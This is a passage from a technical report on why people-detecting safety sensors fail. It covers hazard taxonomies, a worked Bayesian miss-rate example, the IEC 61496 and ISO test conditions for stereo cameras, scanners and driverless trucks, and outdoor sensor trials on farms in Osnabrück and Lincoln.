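Field data can reveal conditions in which detection fails. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving began with crashes in glare, fog and dust, and those conditions now belong on any list for a camera-only car. Crash reports can also suggest the wrong condition. The Uber crash happened in the dark, but the lidar and radar had detected the pedestrian, so "a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk" would be a more accurate entry than "darkness".

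Fleets of cars or robots can supply far more data than crashes can, but missed detections are harder to find in it than false alarms. A machine records an event when it stops for nothing, and its operator may report the stop, but it records nothing unusual when it misses a person and happens not to hit them. Engineers can search for indirect signs of a miss, such as a driver who braked hard when the system had detected nothing, or a radar echo where the camera had detected only empty road. These searches will not find a person whom every sensor missed and no driver reacted to.

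The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Expert analysis mainly deals with known hazards, although guide words can help experts find a few new ones. Finding unknown hazards also takes exploratory testing and experience from use, because people tend to list what they have already seen or can imagine.

### Describing where the machine will work

A description of the operational design domain helps engineers search for difficult conditions more systematically. ISO 34503, a standard for automated road vehicles, groups the domain's attributes into scenery (fixed things such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (including weather and light) and dynamic elements (including other traffic). A manufacturer states which values of each attribute its system is meant to handle, and engineers can then ask which sensor each value might affect.

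This adds ordinary conditions that nobody thinks of as hazards, such as dusk or a wet road, and shows where a manufacturer has made no decision. It also gives teams a shared vocabulary, which should reduce some of the disagreement seen with the checklist.

A taxonomy of places and weather leaves out much of what matters to a particular sensor. It may list a building beside the road but not the brick pattern on its wall. It may list air temperature, but that does not determine the sensor's temperature. It probably also omits the clothes of the person in front of the car. A taxonomy for a farm machine needs further attributes, such as the height of the crop and the dust the machine raises.

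Engineers can close some of these gaps by adding attributes for each sensor. For a stereo camera, these might include the spacing and direction of patterns on walls and clothes. The list grows quickly, though, and few of its attributes will affect a radar.

### Learning conditions from recorded data

Engineers can also record the conditions for many detections and misses, then use software to find which conditions go with the misses. A simple count can give the wrong answer because conditions tend to occur together. A Bayesian network accounts for this with a diagram in which each condition is a node and an arrow runs from each condition to any condition it influences. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it.

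Take an invented example in which a lidar's misses depend on rain and on the darkness of a person's coat:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| People in dark coats | 20% | 60% |
| Misses, light coat | 1% | 2% |
| Misses, dark coat | 5% | 10% |

The overall miss rate in rain adds up the cases for each coat:

*P(miss | rain) = Σ P(miss | coat, rain) × P(coat | rain)*

This gives 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%, compared with 1.8% in dry weather. Misses are therefore almost four times as common in rain, but for a person in a given coat, rain only doubles the miss rate. The rest of the increase comes from more people wearing dark coats when it rains. A team that tested only light coats in the rain would measure a miss rate of 2% and might conclude that the lidar works well in rain.

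Engineers can also use the network to infer the likely circumstances of a miss. If the lidar misses someone in the rain, the probability that the person wore a dark coat is 6 / 6.8, or 88%. They can use such probabilities to decide which recordings to examine first.

The structure of the network also reduces the amount of data needed. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 recordings would provide about ten for each. At a miss rate of 5%, each combination would average half a miss, too few to estimate its miss rate. If only three of the conditions affect detection directly, the table for misses has eight rows, with about 1,250 recordings each if they are evenly spread. But someone has to choose those three conditions, or the software has to infer them from the same limited data, and a wrong choice can hide a dangerous combination.

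A network can only include conditions that were recorded. If the data contain rain and distance but not clothing, the effect of dark coats will show up as an effect of rain. But if the miss rate in dry weather is 1% at one site and 8% at another, and the recorded conditions are the same, something unrecorded probably differs between the sites, and engineers can look through the recordings to find it. An arrow learned from data also does not prove a cause. To confirm a cause, engineers have to change the condition and keep everything else the same, as ADAC did with the dummy's clothes.

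A language model could draft an interpretation of each of the 884 combinations in far less than the year the original team needed, or sort thousands of written incident reports by condition. It would probably be good at listing hazards that people have already described. But a model asked for a hazard will usually supply one, even for a combination the experts would have called meaningless, so people would still have to pick out the important entries from those that are only plausible.

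### Gaps that remain when methods are combined

Combining the methods helps most when they miss different conditions. For example, the checklist includes reflective clothing in abstract form, but a taxonomy of roads and weather would probably omit it, and a Bayesian network would reveal it only if someone had recorded what people wore. Crash data might take years to reveal the problem, because few pedestrians wear full reflective workwear and crash reports may not mention it. ADAC found the problem by changing the clothes in a standard test, much as engineers would when applying a HAZOP guide word such as "other than".

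Sensor temperature is easier to add, because an inexpensive thermometer on the sensor lets the machine record the temperature with every detection. Movement behind a person is harder to add. A taxonomy may list a passing forklift and a worker as separate attributes, but detection problems arise when the forklift moves behind the worker. An analyst has to describe that arrangement as its own condition before anyone can test it or search for it in recorded data.

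## Test conditions in standards for machine safety sensors

Makers of factory safety sensors start from the test conditions in the IEC 61496 series, which has a general part and separate parts for individual types of sensor. The part for stereo cameras, TS 61496-4-3, most closely matches the conditions in this report. It specifies lamps, temperatures and test objects, and includes a rule for repeating patterns.

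In the IEC's example, fences or walls close off two sides of a robot and a stereo camera monitors the other two. The robot stops when a person enters the detection zone.

### Two ways to pass

The specification has two pass levels. At the stricter level, the device must keep working normally, detecting the test piece when it is in the zone and letting the machine run when the zone is empty. At the other level, the device may stop the machine unnecessarily but must not fail to danger.

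The lighting requirements show how the two levels fit together. The camera must work normally from 100 to 1,500 lux, or over a wider range if its supplier promises one. Outside that range it may stop working normally, provided that it switches the machine off. If the lights in the hall go out, for example, a camera fails the test if it can no longer detect people but lets the robot keep running.

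Both levels are necessary. A device that always held its outputs at OFF would never fail to danger, but it would be unusable. Requiring the camera to work normally in all light would probably exclude every product on the market.

### The conditions

The table lists the main conditions. The background is a plain grey surface that reflects 27% to 33% of the light. A white test piece stands out against it, while a test piece of the same grey is hard to detect.

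| Condition | Level | Test piece | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 100 lux | Grey | Works normally |
| Fading light | From 100 lux down to 0 | Grey | No failure to danger |
| Filament lamp on the background | 1,500 lux | White | Works normally |
| Filament lamp on the background | 3,000 lux | Grey | No failure to danger |
| Shadow on the background | 1,500 lux, at most 750 in the shadow | White | Works normally |
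| Filament lamp on the camera | 1,500 lux | White | Works normally |
| Fluorescent lamps on the camera | 750 lux | White | Works normally |
| Filament or fluorescent lamps on the camera | 3,000 lux | Grey | No failure to danger |
| Flashing beacon on the background | At least 2 m above it | White | Works normally |
| Flashing beacon on the camera | 3 m away | Grey | No failure to danger |
| Laser pointer on the background or camera | Up to 1 mW on the camera | Grey | No failure to danger |
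| Direct sunlight on the background | 100,000 lux | By analysis or a suitable lamp | No failure to danger |
| Hot or cold air | 50 °C and 0 °C, or the device's own limits | White | Works normally |
| Repeating pattern on the background | Worst case found by analysis | Grey or white | No failure to danger |

In the tests with light on the background, the testers move the filament lamp's beam or the laser spot across the background at 0.1 to 1 metre per second, imitating a moving patch of light. The shadow used in testing has to be larger than the smallest object the camera is rated to detect, so software that mistakes shadows for objects will stop the machine and fail the test.

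In the fading-light test, the grey piece is in the zone while the light fades, so the camera has to either detect it or switch off. The test could expose a camera that checks itself only by image brightness, because automatic exposure can keep that brightness steady as the light falls.

Sunlight is tested less directly. The brightest lamp test uses 3,000 lux, and full sun, at 100,000 lux, is 33 times brighter. For these brighter conditions, suppliers may analyse the optics and electronics instead of testing the whole camera. The table also lists sunlight only on the background. A general clause forbids failure to danger in direct sunlight, but no listed test shines light as bright as full sun into the lens, as a low sun through an open loading door might.

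None of the rows covers flickering LED ceiling lamps. The specification calls for further tests where the supplier's analysis shows they are needed, so how well a camera works under a particular factory's lamps may depend on whether an engineer considered them.

### Test pieces

The size and shape of the test piece depend on what the camera has to protect:

- a cylinder 14 mm across for a finger
- a cone widening from 20 to 40 mm for a hand
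- a cone and cylinder up to 55 mm across for an arm
- a metre-long cone widening from 50 to 117 mm for a leg
- a sphere of at most 200 mm on a thin rod for a whole body

The sphere represents the thickness of a body, so it is much smaller than a standing adult and is a fairly demanding target for a camera that only has to detect that something is there. It would be a poor target for a neural network trained to recognise people, because it has no head, arms or clothing.

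The camera has to detect four test pieces against the grey background: one grey, one black, one white and one retroreflective. The black piece reflects less than 5% of the light, and the white piece reflects more than 70%. The testers place each piece at three distances, in the middle and in the corner of the image, which gives 24 combinations. The pieces may stand still or move at up to 1.6 metres per second.

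Factory cameras therefore have to pass a test with retroreflective material, which the standard road tests leave out. Measured almost in line with the light, the material must return at least 330 candelas per square metre for each lux that falls on it, which makes it about 3,500 times as bright as the grey piece. It most strongly affects a stereo camera with its own pattern projector close to the lenses. The test is probably much easier for a camera that relies on ceiling lamps, because the material sends most of their light back to the ceiling.

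However, a uniformly reflective sphere differs from a person wearing bright strips around the ankles. If the cars in ADAC's test of reflective clothing failed because their software misclassified the strips, the sphere test would not have revealed the problem.

### Easy and difficult conditions together

Many of the tests vary one condition at a time. The minimum list requires temperature tests only with the white sphere against a grey background at one position. Heat causes noise and misalignment, which matter most for faint, distant objects, so a hot camera could detect the white sphere and still miss a grey one. Testers may keep the camera in a climate chamber with a window during the test, or open the chamber and start the test within a minute.

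The specification requires the camera to maintain its stated detection capability under all the listed environmental conditions, so a camera that missed the grey sphere at 50 °C would not comply. But the minimum tests do not check for this failure, so the supplier has to rule it out by analysis. The same applies to position errors, because the list includes a test of position accuracy with the grey piece but sets no temperature for it.

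Another test is a good check for whether a device can detect people who stand still. Testers leave a test piece in the zone for 96 hours with the device running, and the device must still detect it. A camera that relied only on background subtraction would fail on the first day.

Other tests cover dirt, smoke, condensation and a covered lens. In one, the testers place a thin dark rod in front of the camera and pass the black test piece behind it. Suppliers also have to warn users about outside influences that could weaken detection but aren't covered by the specification. The specification's examples include weld splatter, infrared remote controls, rain, snow and rising warm air.

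### A repeating pattern, from analysis to verdict

The worst repeating pattern for a stereo camera depends on the spacing of its lenses, its resolution and its matching software. Under the specification, suppliers therefore work out the worst case for their own device, considering the size, shape and contrast of the pattern. The specification's examples are a checkerboard, circles, a square grid and a hexagonal grid.

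In a hypothetical example, a camera is mounted 4 metres above a factory floor and points straight down. Its lenses are 10 cm apart and its focal length is 800 pixels. It has to detect a 20 cm sphere anywhere between 1 metre below the camera and half a metre above the floor.

The analysis starts with the size of the pattern. One repeat of *p* metres on the floor covers

*800 × p / 4 = 200p pixels*

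Repeated patterns can cause harmful false matches when the repeat is between 1 and 30 cm. A repeat of less than 1 cm covers less than two pixels, so the camera cannot record it properly. The upper limit depends on the range of disparities that the software searches. The floor has a true disparity of 20 pixels, and the search ends at 80, the disparity of an object 1 metre from the camera. If the repeat covers more than 60 pixels, or 30 cm, the first false match on the near side falls outside the search.

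Missing distances are more dangerous than a match that makes the floor look too near, because they could hide the sphere, while the false match only stops the machine. Suppose the software discards any pixel with two equally good matches. The plain grey sphere has few details, so the software finds it mainly by its rim, where each patch of the image also contains some floor. If the floor's pattern makes those patches ambiguous, the software may discard the rim and lose the sphere.

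Fine dark and light squares blur together in the image. If the dark squares reflect 4% of the light and the pale squares 56%, they average 30%, the same as the grey sphere, which leaves little contrast between the sphere and the blurred pattern. The engineers choose the grey piece for this reason, and they print checkerboards with repeats of 2, 5 and 10 cm.

They also have to find the distance between sphere and floor at which detection is weakest, by lowering the sphere in small steps over each checkerboard. They then run the test at that distance, both with the sphere still and with it moving at speeds up to 1.6 metres per second.

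The verdict depends on what the device does:

| Behaviour over the checkerboard | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It detects the sphere in every run | Pass |
| It cannot detect anything, switches the machine off and keeps it off | Pass |
| It detects only spheres of 26 cm or more, and switches the machine off after 3 seconds | Pass |
| It detects only spheres of 26 cm or more, and switches the machine off after 8 seconds | Fail |
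| It switches the machine off, then on again with the pattern still there | Fail |
| It leaves the machine running with the 20 cm sphere in the zone | Fail |

The third and fourth rows follow from the rule for partial loss. If a pattern weakens detection without destroying it, the device must switch the machine off within five seconds. Whether the loss is partial or complete, the device must keep the machine off for as long as the pattern is present.

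To pass, the device must detect when it cannot measure distances reliably. The sphere is about 46 pixels wide at the bottom of the zone, so a region of that size with no reliable distances could contain it. A simple solution is to treat any such region as an obstacle.

A buyer should ask how the device passed, because all three passing devices are equally acceptable under the rule, but only the first can guard a machine above a tiled floor. With the second, the machine would never start.

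The rule also covers only patterns on the background or in the margin around the detection zone, not patterns on a person, such as a striped jacket. None of the default test pieces has stripes. Suppliers must consider a test piece's texture, so a careful supplier might add a striped one, but the minimum list doesn't require it. As the earlier example showed, a striped jacket can make the sensor place its wearer outside the zone.

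### Five seconds is a long time

The five-second limit also applies to partial loss of detection from dirt on the window. It looks less strict next to the distances at which these cameras protect people. For a camera guarding against whole-body entry, the IEC's formula for the distance between the edge of the detection zone and the danger is

*S = K × T + C + C_tz + d*

where *K* is a walking speed of 1,600 mm per second, *T* the time in which the whole system stops, *C* an arm's reach of 850 mm, *C_tz* a margin for measurement errors and *d* the size of the test piece. With a stopping time of half a second, a margin of 150 mm and a 200 mm sphere, the distance is 2 metres.

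A person walks 2 metres in 1.25 seconds and 8 metres in 5 seconds. Someone who enters just after a pattern appears could reach the robot before the camera has to react to the pattern. The camera may still detect them, because the pattern only weakens its detection capability and an adult is much larger than the sphere. Most patterns are fixed features such as floors and walls, which are there when the machine starts, and the limit seems reasonable for those. It seems less reasonable for a wire cage that a forklift sets down in the background while people are working nearby.

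### What changes when the camera moves

The stereo specification covers fixed installations, but not moving devices or complex classification, such as telling a person from a pallet. The IEC adds that outdoor use, colour techniques, changing backgrounds and horizontally aimed cameras may need further requirements and tests.

A warehouse robot with a forward-facing stereo camera has at least three of these features: it moves, its camera points horizontally, and the background changes every second. Passing TS 61496-4-3 is useful evidence about the camera's lenses, electronics and self-checks, but it does not establish that the camera can protect people from the robot.

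Some of the rules would work poorly on a robot even if a supplier applied them voluntarily. The tests for interfering light normally keep a set distance between the detection zone and the background, but a robot may drive up to a wall. If a robot had to stop for every slatted door and rack, it would rarely complete a delivery. At 1.5 metres per second, it would travel 7.5 metres in the five seconds allowed for partial loss, much farther than a normal protective field extends.

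The robot's maker can therefore leave the safety function to a sensor whose standard fits better, usually a laser scanner, and use the camera as an extra. Or it can make a separate safety case for the camera under a more general specification, which takes more work and leaves more to judgement.

### Laser scanners, radar and everything else

The table compares the stereo specification with its closest relatives.

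| | Stereo cameras: TS 61496-4-3 | Laser scanners and time-of-flight cameras: 61496-3 | Radar: TS 61496-5 | Other sensors and uses: TS 62998-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | Second, 2022 | Fourth, 2025 | 2023 | First, 2019 |
| Typical difficulties | Lamps, low contrast, repeating patterns | Lamps, dark surfaces, backgrounds, indirect reflections | Tiny movements, still and moving objects nearby | Depends on the sensor and the place |
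| Setting | Indoors; outdoor use may need more tests | No outdoor requirements or tests | Industrial sites, adults only | Indoors, outdoors and in public |
| Sensor on a moving machine | Not considered | Not excluded | Not considered | Among the intended uses |

The differences largely follow from what each sensor measures. Very dark objects are a problem for a laser scanner, but because it supplies its own light, a grey object on a grey wall is not especially difficult. The IEC (2008), in an edition since replaced, required the black test piece for scanners to reflect only 1.6% to 2.0% of the laser light. This range came from measurements of materials such as black velvet, corduroy, rubber boots and shoe leather. The requirement for stereo cameras is less strict, as their black test piece may reflect anything below 5%.

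A scanner that can barely detect a large grey surface with 30% reflectance at 20 metres would detect a black one with 1.8% reflectance only up to about 5 metres, so testing with the black surface means suppliers must state the shorter range. In the 2025 edition of its standard, the IEC still warns that scanners may miss mirror-like objects, or objects darker than the clothing on which it based the 1.8% limit.

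Scanners are also tested for multi-path reflection, in which light bounces off a second surface before it returns. The longer path can make an object seem farther away than it is, which is more dangerous than making it seem closer. Further tests cover light reflected by the background and interference from a second scanner of the same design.

The new edition also extends the permitted infrared wavelengths from 950 to 1,100 nanometres. The IEC's marked-up version shows that, in the lower of the two safety classes, a device that tests itself often enough now has one minute, up from five seconds, to identify a fault that weakens detection. This deadline applies to broken parts, not to patterns or glare, but the machine keeps running with weakened protection until the device identifies the fault.

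The 2025 edition omits the previous edition's worked example of a scanner on an automatic guided vehicle (IEC, 2018). The omission does not forbid such use, and the scope still does not exclude moving scanners, although it has such an exclusion for stereo cameras.

Of all the tests in these documents, the radar specification's tests with interfering objects come closest to testing movement behind a person.

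TS 62998-1 is meant to fill a gap between the IEC 61496 series and general standards for safe electronics, for systems such as driverless vehicles, service robots and combinations of different sensors. The IEC explains that the 61496 series assumes typical indoor industrial conditions and sensors that detect parts of adult bodies by their shape and reflectivity. The general standards cover almost any product but give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect a person in particular surroundings.

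The document allows for sensors that classify objects, and it includes body measurements of children. It also notes that sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands as well as people. For weather and temperature, it refers mainly to general classes of environmental conditions, and one of its examples uses the classes for equipment on ground vehicles. The supplier must choose the classes that fit the place where the machine will work.

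This flexibility means that two stereo cameras that follow TS 62998-1 may have been tested under quite different conditions, whereas two that pass TS 61496-4-3 have both been tested with a grey sphere at 100 lux. A buyer of a camera that follows TS 62998-1 therefore has to read the documents and not just the certificate.

TS 62998-1 also describes sensors that supply confidence information with each measurement or decision. A robot could use this information to slow down when its camera is performing poorly, whereas a device with only ON and OFF states would have to stop it. This suits mobile machines well, but it works only if the confidence falls when detection gets worse. The neural networks in the earlier sections often missed people without any drop in confidence.

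Three of the four documents in the table are technical specifications, which the IEC publishes when it cannot get enough support for a full standard or when the technology is still developing. The fourth, for laser scanners, is a full international standard. Both it and the stereo specification recommend independent expert review because so much depends on analysis. They state that a device is unsuitable for safety use if the review cannot establish high confidence in it.

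### Driverless trucks and service robots

Sensor standards cover the device, and other standards cover the machine that carries it. For driverless industrial trucks, the machine standard is ISO 3691-4, whose second edition dates from 2023. It requires the truck to detect people in its path and stop before its rigid parts hit them. One test piece is a cylinder 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long, laid across the path, which roughly represents a person lying down. The other is an upright cylinder 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm high, which roughly represents a leg.

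If a scanner measures in a single flat plane more than 20 cm above the floor, the plane passes over the lying cylinder and the truck does not stop, however good the light.

ISO 3691-4 is for trucks in workplaces and does not deal with the extra hazards of public areas or extreme climates. It relies largely on the sensor standards to cover light and temperature. The standard for a truck's laser scanner has no outdoor tests either, so a truck that drives from a dim hall into a sunny yard needs more evidence than passing the indoor test with the two cylinders.

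ISO 13482 applies to service robots. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things in a home or carry a person. ISO later drafted a revision for service robots in general, so a certificate should state which edition it refers to.

The 2014 edition starts from a risk assessment. The manufacturer has to consider collisions with people and the effects of the surroundings, then show that the protective measures are good enough. Unlike the stereo specification, it has no table of lamps and lux levels. The omission is understandable, because a home may contain patterned carpets, mirrors, low sun through a window and a child on the floor, and no short list would fit every robot. But the manufacturer is left to choose the test conditions, and how well a robot is tested depends on that choice.

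## Long outdoor trials on farms

A farm robot may face fog, low sun, dust from its own wheels and a dirty lens all at once on an autumn morning. Laboratory tests usually vary one of these conditions at a time, so a sensor can pass every test and still fail when two occur together.

Suppose a person's echo reaches a lidar at three times the minimum strength it can detect, and that wet clothing and a film of dirt on the sensor's window each halve the echo. With only one of these, the lidar still detects the person because the echo is 1.5 times the minimum, but with both, the echo drops to 0.75 times the minimum and the lidar misses the person.

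### What the farm standard asks for

The German company Strautmann built a driverless feeding mixer that prepares fodder for cattle and drives at up to 2 metres per second. According to Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues (2021), in *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, the machine could already drive and feed cattle but still lacked a sensor that could protect people both indoors and outdoors.

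People are harder to protect on farms than in robot cells. Children can wander in, crops can hide a person, and the view in front of a moving machine changes constantly.

*Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* (Komesker, Meltebrink and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2018 edition of ISO 18497, the standard for automated farm machines. It required manufacturers to define a warning zone around the machine and a smaller hazard zone inside it. The machine had to give an alarm when a person entered the warning zone and reach a safe state before they entered the hazard zone. But the standard included no method for measuring whether a sensor could monitor those zones reliably in fog or dust.

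A month after that paper appeared, ISO replaced the 2018 edition with a four-part series. Part 2 of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) covers obstacle protection but excludes detailed verification requirements. Its recommendations for the two zones and its material on detection performance are in "informative" annexes, which give guidance rather than requirements. Part 4 covers verification and validation, but its material on environmental influences, test objects and example test procedures is also informative. Manufacturers now have more help in designing a test, but these annexes don't require any particular test in fog, rain or dust. ISO expects later standards for specific types of machine to fill in the details.

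### The test stand in Osnabrück

To find a sensor for the feeding mixer, the University of Applied Sciences Osnabrück and its partners built an outdoor test stand on a farm, between a silo and a cultivated field. One motorised frame moves the sensors at up to 2 metres per second, and a second moves a dummy at up to 2.3 metres per second, about the speed of a jogger.

Eight manufacturers supplied 15 detection systems: six ultrasonic sensors (which time echoes of sound), four lidars, three radars, one time-of-flight camera and one stereo camera. Each manufacturer adjusted its own systems for the site. This avoids errors by testers who don't know the product, but the systems may perform worse when a farmer installs them.

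The dummy, from Euro NCAP's braking tests, represents a child aged six or seven. Its usual clothes reflect 40% to 60% of near-infrared light, so the researchers dressed it in black cotton that reflects less than 2%. By the inverse-square rule, a lidar that could only just detect the original dummy at 10 metres would have to be within about 2 metres to detect the darker one. The cotton is hard for lidar to detect, but not necessarily for a camera. The stand did not use reflective workwear, which most of the cars in ADAC's test handled badly.

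A test run starts automatically every three hours, day and night, and the weather station triggers extra runs in conditions such as rain or fog. In some scenarios the dummy stands in front of stationary sensors or zigzags through their detection zones. In others, the sensors move too.

Meltebrink and colleagues did not test a moving machine approaching a person who stands still. Adding this case would have lengthened the runs, giving the weather more time to change, and the scenarios in which both move reach higher relative speeds. The omission is serious for radar because some filters on moving radars discard echoes from anything stationary.

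### From points to a map

Every 6 milliseconds, the stand records where the dummy is relative to the sensor and whether the sensor reports an object in its zone. Komesker and colleagues give the interval as 3 milliseconds, the shortest the equipment allows. At full speed the dummy moves 1.4 cm in 6 milliseconds, so the recorded points almost merge into lines. One measurement contains up to 25,000 points.

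Software colours each point green if the sensor reported an object and black if it did not. It then draws an outline around connected green points and cuts out any black patches. The result is the Real Environment Detection Area (REDA), the area where the sensor responded in that day's weather. The researchers lay it over the specified zone to compare the two, and each point falls into one of four groups:

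| | Sensor reports an object | Sensor reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy inside the zone | Correct detection | Missed detection |
| Dummy outside the zone | False alarm | Correct non-detection |

A fence keeps people and animals out, so the researchers attribute unexpected results to the surroundings. But when a sensor outputs only yes or no, they can't tell from the output what it detected. If fog triggers the sensor while the dummy is in the zone, the map shows a correct detection even if the sensor missed the dummy.

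The weather station measures temperature, humidity, rain, wind, solar radiation and visibility. The researchers sort the results into classes, using the Beaufort scale for wind and eight classes for visibility. They can then compare all the maps from one class, or stack maps from several classes to find the area that the sensor covered in all of them. If fog leaves a gap in a lidar's map, they can look for another sensor that covers it.

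These classes are less informative about glare and heat. Solar radiation indicates how bright the day is but not whether the sun is shining into the lens, so the researchers suggest adding the sun's angle. They list air temperature among their measurements but not the temperature inside each sensor. The stand also has no striped walls, and no forklifts pass behind the dummy.

### What the stand found

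The researchers collected more than 6,000 measurements per system over 250 days but have published detailed results for only a small part of them. Most of their examples come from one lidar that scans in a single plane.

In the same weather, this lidar's map matched the specified zone better with a reaction time of 80 milliseconds than with 320. At full speed, the dummy moves 18 cm in the shorter time and 74 cm in the longer. The shorter setting may be worse in rain, though, because a longer reaction time lets the software filter out very brief echoes.

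In fog with visibility below 200 metres, the lidar's map was much larger than the specified zone, which means false alarms. It matched the zone far better without fog. When the researchers stacked maps from five weather conditions, fog also reduced their common area the most, which suggests missed detections. Fog can cause both problems, since it can produce false echoes in one run and weaken the dummy's echo in another. The published maps do not include a miss rate for fog, so it is unclear which problem is more common.

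Another example compares a radar map and a stereo-camera map, each covering 20 square metres. The radar's consisted of separate patches with gaps, while the camera's was in one piece. The researchers measured this difference by compactness:

*C = 4πA / P²*

where *A* is the area and *P* the length of its outline. A circle scores 1. The camera's map scored 0.82 and the radar's 0.16, so their outlines were about 17.5 and 40 metres long. This shows why area alone is a poor measure, but one map from each sensor cannot show which is generally better.

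The researchers also compared the areas of 141 lidar maps and flagged those more than one standard deviation from the average. If the areas follow a bell curve, this flags about 45 maps even when the weather has no effect. A flagged map is therefore a reason to check the weather records, but it doesn't prove that weather caused the difference. The method can also miss a sensor that always performs badly, because its bad maps would be close to its own average.

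### Why fog, rain and dust cause different errors

Meteorologists define visibility in fog as roughly the distance over which a beam loses 95% of its light. The share that survives a distance *d* is

*T = 0.05^(d/V)*

where *V* is the visibility. For a lidar, *d* is twice the distance to the person. The table shows how much of the light remains, compared with clear air.

| Visibility | Person at 5 metres | Person at 30 metres |
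|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 86% | 41% |
| 50 metres | 55% | 3% |

Fog with 200 metres of visibility hardly weakens the echo at the short distances that matter to a slow farm robot. The false alarms more likely come from droplets close to the sensor, which reflect some of the pulse straight back. A lidar sensitive enough to detect black cotton may well detect these droplets too. The weakened echo is a bigger problem for a car, which has to detect people much farther away.

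Raindrops are larger and farther apart than fog droplets, so they tend to cause brief, scattered echoes that software can filter out. Drops on the sensor's window last longer, and they distort a camera's image and bend a lidar's beams.

Dust scatters light much as fog does, but a farm machine can raise its own cloud and carry it along. Some of the dust stays on the sensor's window after the air clears. Komesker and colleagues explain that dust can hide a person's shape from a camera, while a laser scanner may detect the dust itself and stop the machine. Radar usually works better in dust and fog because its wavelength is much larger than a dust grain or fog droplet, although heavy rain and a wet cover can weaken its signal.

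The published results from Osnabrück include no detection rates for rain or dust.

### Three scores for a sensor

Komesker and colleagues proposed three scores to make the maps easier for machine builders to use. The paper lists two affiliations, one of which is the sensor maker SICK, which employed five of the authors and supplied the data. SICK has an interest in how buyers compare sensors, but the formulas are simple enough for anyone to check.

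The method first allows for the sensor's reaction time. If a person enters the zone at speed *v* and the sensor takes time *t* to respond, the edge of the expected detection area moves inwards by

*s = v × t*

At the lidar's slower setting and the dummy's full speed, the shift is 74 cm. The method also discards points near the shifted edge, where part of the dummy may already have been inside. Shifting the edge avoids counting a known delay as a sensor failure, but a person still gets 74 cm farther into the zone before the sensor responds, so the machine's designer has to make the zone larger to compensate.

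The remaining points go into three formulas:

*Reliability = TP / (TP + FN) × 100%*

*Availability = TN / (TN + FP) × 100%*

*Usability = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) × 100%*

*TP* is the number of correct detections, *FN* missed detections, *FP* false alarms and *TN* correct non-detections.

Komesker and colleagues illustrate the scores with values that do not come from a real sensor: 84.44% for Reliability, 90.96% for Availability and 88.67% for Usability. The following set of 10,000 points produces the same scores:

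| | Reported an object | Reported nothing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,510 points inside | 2,964 | 546 | Reliability: 84.44% |
| 6,490 points outside | 587 | 5,903 | Availability: 90.96% |
| All 10,000 points | – | – | Usability: 88.67% |

Usability is the least useful of the three for safety because it depends on how far the dummy travels outside the zone. If only 10% of the points were inside and the sensor performed as before, Usability would rise to 90.3%. A sensor that never detected anything in that test would have a Usability of 90% and a Reliability of zero.

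Because reliability counts points rather than people, a sensor that misses the dummy for the first 16% of every crossing scores about the same as one that detects it throughout most crossings but misses it completely in 16% of them. The first sensor reacts late, which a larger zone may fix, but the second leaves some people with no protection.

Availability is not the share of time that the robot can work, although Komesker and colleagues interpret it that way. A 30-millisecond false alarm every second would affect only 3% of the points but could stop the robot each time.

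They suggest that standards could eventually require a minimum score for each performance level, for example a Reliability above 90% for level c. Performance levels grade safety controls by how rarely they fail dangerously, and level c allows at most three dangerous failures per million hours. Reliability is a share of points on a map, so converting it into an hourly failure rate would also require data on how often people enter the zone and how long each miss lasts.

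### Making fog to order

In a fog chamber, testers can thicken the fog until a sensor fails, then repeat the test with another sensor. Komesker and colleagues cite a measure for such low-visibility tests, the minimum object-detectable transmittance, which Sumi, Kim and Kodama proposed in 2021. It is the smallest share of light the air can let through while the sensor still detects the object.

A hypothetical sensor might need 30% of the light to cross the 5 metres between it and a person. By the formula above, it would work in fog with visibility down to about 12 metres. The Osnabrück stand could measure that limit only if the fog happened to become that thick.

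agrifoodTEF, a European network of test facilities for farm technology, offers rain and fog tests for complete farm robots at the PAVIN platform in Clermont-Ferrand, France. Its testers check for missed detections and false alarms, and whether the robot sends the right safety signals. Customers receive a report on their own machine, which is useful to them but does not provide public evidence about which sensors work best.

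The Osnabrück researchers argue that chambers do not realistically reproduce several weather conditions at once. A chamber can combine some of them, such as rain and darkness, but testers have to think of the combination first.

### The Lincoln procedure

The University of Lincoln hosts a much simpler human–robot interaction test for farm robots, *HRI* (2025), from the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet). The robot must pass a separate offline test before real people take part.

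The testers keep the robot stationary on a path 10 to 20 metres long, for example in a strawberry tunnel. They place a person or object within range of its sensors, or move one across its view, and the robot signals when it detects something. An observer records the result and, if available, the time and distance of the detection. The testers then vary the distance, angle, lighting, type of object and how much of it is hidden.

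| | Osnabrück test stand | Lincoln procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Child-sized dummy in black cotton | Adult-sized dummies and real adults; light, dark or high-visibility clothing |
| Sensor movement | Stationary or up to 2 m/s | Stationary |
| Light | Natural light, day and night | 100–1,000 lux for camera-based systems |
| Temperature | Whatever occurs | 10–30 °C |
| Rain, fog and dust | Measured when they occur | Not among the listed conditions |
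| Main result | Map of detections | Share of trials with a detection |

The test report must state the lighting, temperature, humidity and ground conditions. The ground must be firm and dry, and the humidity no higher than 80%, which excludes most fog. The permitted light range excludes night and most of the working day, because even a cloudy day often exceeds 10,000 lux.

The procedure covers clothing and posture better than tests with the Osnabrück dummy because it uses real people, some carrying trays or boxes and some partly hidden. It could reveal a problem with high-visibility clothing that the dummy could not.

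ARRNet defines the detection rate as successful detections divided by total trials, but sets no minimum rate or number of trials. The overall rate can also obscure failures to detect people. A robot that detects boxes and trolleys in all 40 trials but people in only 8 of 10 scores 96% overall. The report must also include the rate for each scenario, which is more informative. Observers note false alarms, but these do not lower the detection rate, so a robot that signalled constantly would score 100%.

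### Waiting for rare weather

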